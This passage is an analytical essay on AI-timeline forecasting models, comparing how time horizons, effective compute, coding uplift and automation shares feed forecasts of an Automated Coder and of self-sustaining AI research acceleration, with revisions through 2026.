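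AI labour could change the forecast more than human labour does, because it can grow much faster. In the same equation, research labour would have to grow about 6.5-fold a year to fully offset a halving of compute growth. No company could hire at that rate for long, but the number and quality of the AI systems doing its research might grow that fast. The calculation assumes that AI and human researchers are interchangeable and that labour can substitute quite freely for experiments. If research can't proceed without large experiments, extra labour would help less.

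### How the AI Futures Model uses time horizons

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. It has no setting for the horizon elasticity. The forecasters get from compute to coding automation in three steps:

1. They estimate how fast effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone. With that estimate they convert METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute.
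2. They choose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and extend the trend until it gets there. The effective compute at that point becomes the requirement.
3. They simulate how long effective compute takes to reach the requirement, allowing for changes in compute and staffing and for AI that speeds up research.

The first step implicitly uses an elasticity equal to the horizon's growth rate divided by that of effective compute. Overestimating effective compute growth lowers this elasticity and raises the compute requirement, but it also makes the simulated compute grow faster. The errors cancel as long as the inputs keep growing at their past rate.

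Two settings determine the shape of the trend in the second step. The first is the present doubling time, which sets the initial slope. The second is the ratio of the effective compute needed for one doubling of the horizon to the amount needed for the previous doubling. A ratio of 1 makes the horizon a power law in effective compute, and a lower ratio makes its growth superexponential.

The forecasters' median settings have the ratio below 1. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, changed the ratio to 1 and kept his other settings, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Also shortening the doubling time to about four months moved it back to 2030. A reader who tried a ratio of 1 on the model's website got 2042.

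Much of the gap between 2034 and 2042 probably comes from different assumptions about the horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo's median was three years at 80% success, while Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, had a median of about 125 years, which is 5.4 doublings longer. When each doubling takes less compute than the last, the final few take little, so the choice of target hardly affects the forecast date. At a ratio of 1, they take as much compute as the early ones, and some of them come after growth in compute and staff has slowed.

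The reader had asked a critic of the project's earlier forecasts about the 2042 result, and the critic replied that the new model still needed testing against data. The critic argued that the forecasters needed a strong case for keeping a superexponential trend, because the one in *AI 2027* had not held up, while METR's exponential trend had done so for nearly a year after publication. Another participant cared less about the date than about what an 80% horizon of one year would mean, since an AI with that horizon might still be unable to do many jobs.

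The forecasters defend a ratio below 1 mainly by arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must curve upwards at some point. One reader accepted this but denied that it brings an Automated Coder any closer, because the horizon can rise sharply without the underlying capability growing any faster. Lifland answered that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can automate coding. That is reasonable if the required horizon is fixed in advance, but a forecaster who expects horizons to rise sharply should probably also require a longer one.

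In April 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its settings after METR published its new task suite and tested several stronger models. Kokotajlo cut the present doubling time to 4 months, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one, citing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

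At a constant four-month pace, the shorter required horizon would by itself bring the milestone forward by six months. That change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, which a better estimate of the return to compute would not have settled.

### Forecasts without the time horizon

Thomas Kwa proposed an alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa's model has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and it relates effective compute directly to the share of AI research that AI can automate:

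**share automated = σ(v × (ln effective compute − ln compute at 50%))**

The conversion factor is now v, the gain in log-odds of automation per e-fold of effective compute. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, which means effective compute would have to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%.

That range for 1/v can shift a forecast by more than five years. Raising the share of research that AI can automate from 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, to 99% takes 11 doublings of effective compute if 1/v is 1.5 and 31 if it is 4.2. Kwa starts with software improving 5-fold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, which together make 3.7 doublings of effective compute a year. If that pace never changed, 99% automation would be 3 years away with the lower value of 1/v and 8.4 years away with the higher.

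In the full model, automation speeds up research while compute growth gradually slows. The median date for 99% automation is 2032. A low v delays that date more than any other parameter does except β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find. Even so, Kwa found that 1/v had to exceed 3.6 to push the date to 2036. The parameter ranges are educated guesses, and Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, when AI automated very little research.

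Kwa also argued that recent automation makes the latest dates from the AI Futures Model unlikely. If AI automated at most 20% of research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the log-odds of automation on a logistic curve rose by at least 0.88 while, by Kwa's estimate, the horizon grew about eightfold. Extending the curve gives 95% automation at a horizon of 14 years, far short of 125 years. Lifland replied that this method might not narrow the range, because so little was known about the current level of automation or its trend.

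By August the AI Futures Project had adopted a similar approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to set the requirement. One is based on AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

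In their simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially until uplift reaches the level an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide 20x. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. The table varies the first two estimates.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Time to reach 20x |
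|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 months |
| 4x | 5 months | 13 months |

The 1.2x comes from the upper end of a METR study's results, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The 4x is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Even with these extremes, the dates differ by less than two years, whereas the ratio in the horizon method can move the date by about two decades. Some of this narrowing is a real improvement, because the target is easier to define. But some of it comes from assuming in every row that uplift grows exponentially, a trend based on a few surveys.

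Kokotajlo's dates were similar under the horizon, uplift and revenue methods. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, though they admit they may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their existing views.

The full model still uses the conversion factor, because Lifland and colleagues track progress in effective compute and need to know how uplift or revenue responds to it. They treat the ECI as linear in the logarithm of effective compute, calibrated to a current score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year. The revenue method also assumes a second link, based on revenue having risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points so far. If compute growth changes, an error in either link affects the predicted date.

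### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

The 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues set for self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no growth in compute or human labour, comes from three quantities whose product must exceed 1:

**return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per e-fold of efficiency > 1**

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put both at 3-fold a year, so the return is 1. They use their ECI slope of 6.5 for the last term.

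With these values, multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.718 adds 6.5 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, the 6.5 points together multiply effort by 2.718, which is just enough to multiply efficiency by 2.718 again. Above 15%, each round of improvement is larger than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

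The estimate of the actual gain comes from a longer comparison, between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x speed-up, which is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have required a speed-up of about 12x over those 16 points.

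The Llama families' slope of 4 to 5 points per e-fold raises the threshold to 20–25%. The speed-up would then have had to be 25-fold to 55-fold, and self-sustaining acceleration looks much further away.

That conclusion holds only if algorithms improve 3-fold a year. If the forecaster instead infers the rate of algorithmic progress as a residual from the growth of the ECI, a lower slope implies faster progress and so a higher return to research. The table applies both methods. The residual rates assume that the ECI grows by 15 points a year and that training compute grows 3.9-fold a year.

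| ECI points per e-fold | Threshold if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Residual rate of algorithmic progress | Threshold with the residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 15% | 2.6× a year | 18% |
| 5 | 20% | 5× a year | 13% |
| 4 | 25% | 11× a year | 11% |

The order reverses because the strength of the loop depends on how many ECI points a year come from better algorithms. At a lower slope, compute accounts for fewer of the 15 points and algorithms account for more. All the thresholds are above 9%, but at a slope of 4 the margin is either very large or quite small, depending on the source of the algorithmic rate.

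The residual thresholds may be too low because they combine recent ECI growth with an older estimate of how fast research effort grows. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows 5-fold a year instead of 3-fold, every threshold in the table rises by almost half.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the research gain from what companies spend. They model effective AI labour as the number of AI researchers multiplied by a power of their capability. The gain per ECI point then equals that power times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. They take the power to be between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, the share would have to exceed 51% to meet the 15% threshold and 83% to meet a 25% threshold. At 0.15, no share would be enough. They caution that the range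 for the power comes from two separate studies of older models, and no public data show the share.

Their calculation covers only the loop through algorithms. More capable AI also earns revenue that pays for chips and data, so progress could accelerate that way even if the condition above isn't met, though they expect this loop to be slower. They also think the gain per ECI point has been rising, which would make an average over 16 points a poor guide to the gain from the next one.

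### Models that set a compute requirement

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE, a model of automation and the economy, both express the conversion factor as the extra effective compute needed to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also starts from an estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI, then combines it with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the availability and cost of compute.

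In such models, how far an error in the requirement moves the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. At the running example's 3.78 doublings a year, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude in 10.5 months, so Davidson's range of 1 to 8 orders of magnitude for the gap spreads the date over about six years. At the 1.8 doublings a year assumed in earlier forecasts, the same range spread it over 13 years. Faster growth has made these forecasts less sensitive to the requirement, though no one has measured the requirement any better.

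### What later data show

Davidson's original settings put AI able to do all cognitive tasks around 2040. Updating the settings with later data on compute and algorithms, without changing the requirement, moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The main error found from data so far was in how fast the inputs would grow. The requirement remains untested because AI has not yet reached it.

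*AI 2027* allows a more detailed comparison because it made dated predictions for many quantities. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, when they had more data. Those measures include much besides the time horizon, so the shortfall is not an estimate of the error in the conversion factor.

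The project's revisions show how much other assumptions can move a date. In the model behind *AI 2027*, switching from superexponential to exponential horizon growth delayed full coding automation by 20 months, from January 2027 to September 2028. The December 2025 model kept superexponential growth but made Lifland's date five years later, December 2031. Only about one of those years came from revised settings, mostly for the horizon trend. Two came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, one from slower growth in compute and staff, and one from counting experimental compute as an input.

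In November 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80% of which was due to AI, and calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. *AI 2027* had not expected that level until five months later. All of them now think an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The revision was based on evidence about how much AI contributes to research, which does little to show whether the earlier estimates of the conversion factor were right.

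The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues forecast can't be tested yet, because OpenAI's projected compute stays near its old trend until about 2028. They assume that the time horizon starts out doubling every seven months, which already looks too slow. If METR's more recent estimate of 131 days holds until compute growth slows, more of the doublings needed to reach a one-month horizon will come before the slowdown, which will then delay that milestone by less than four years.
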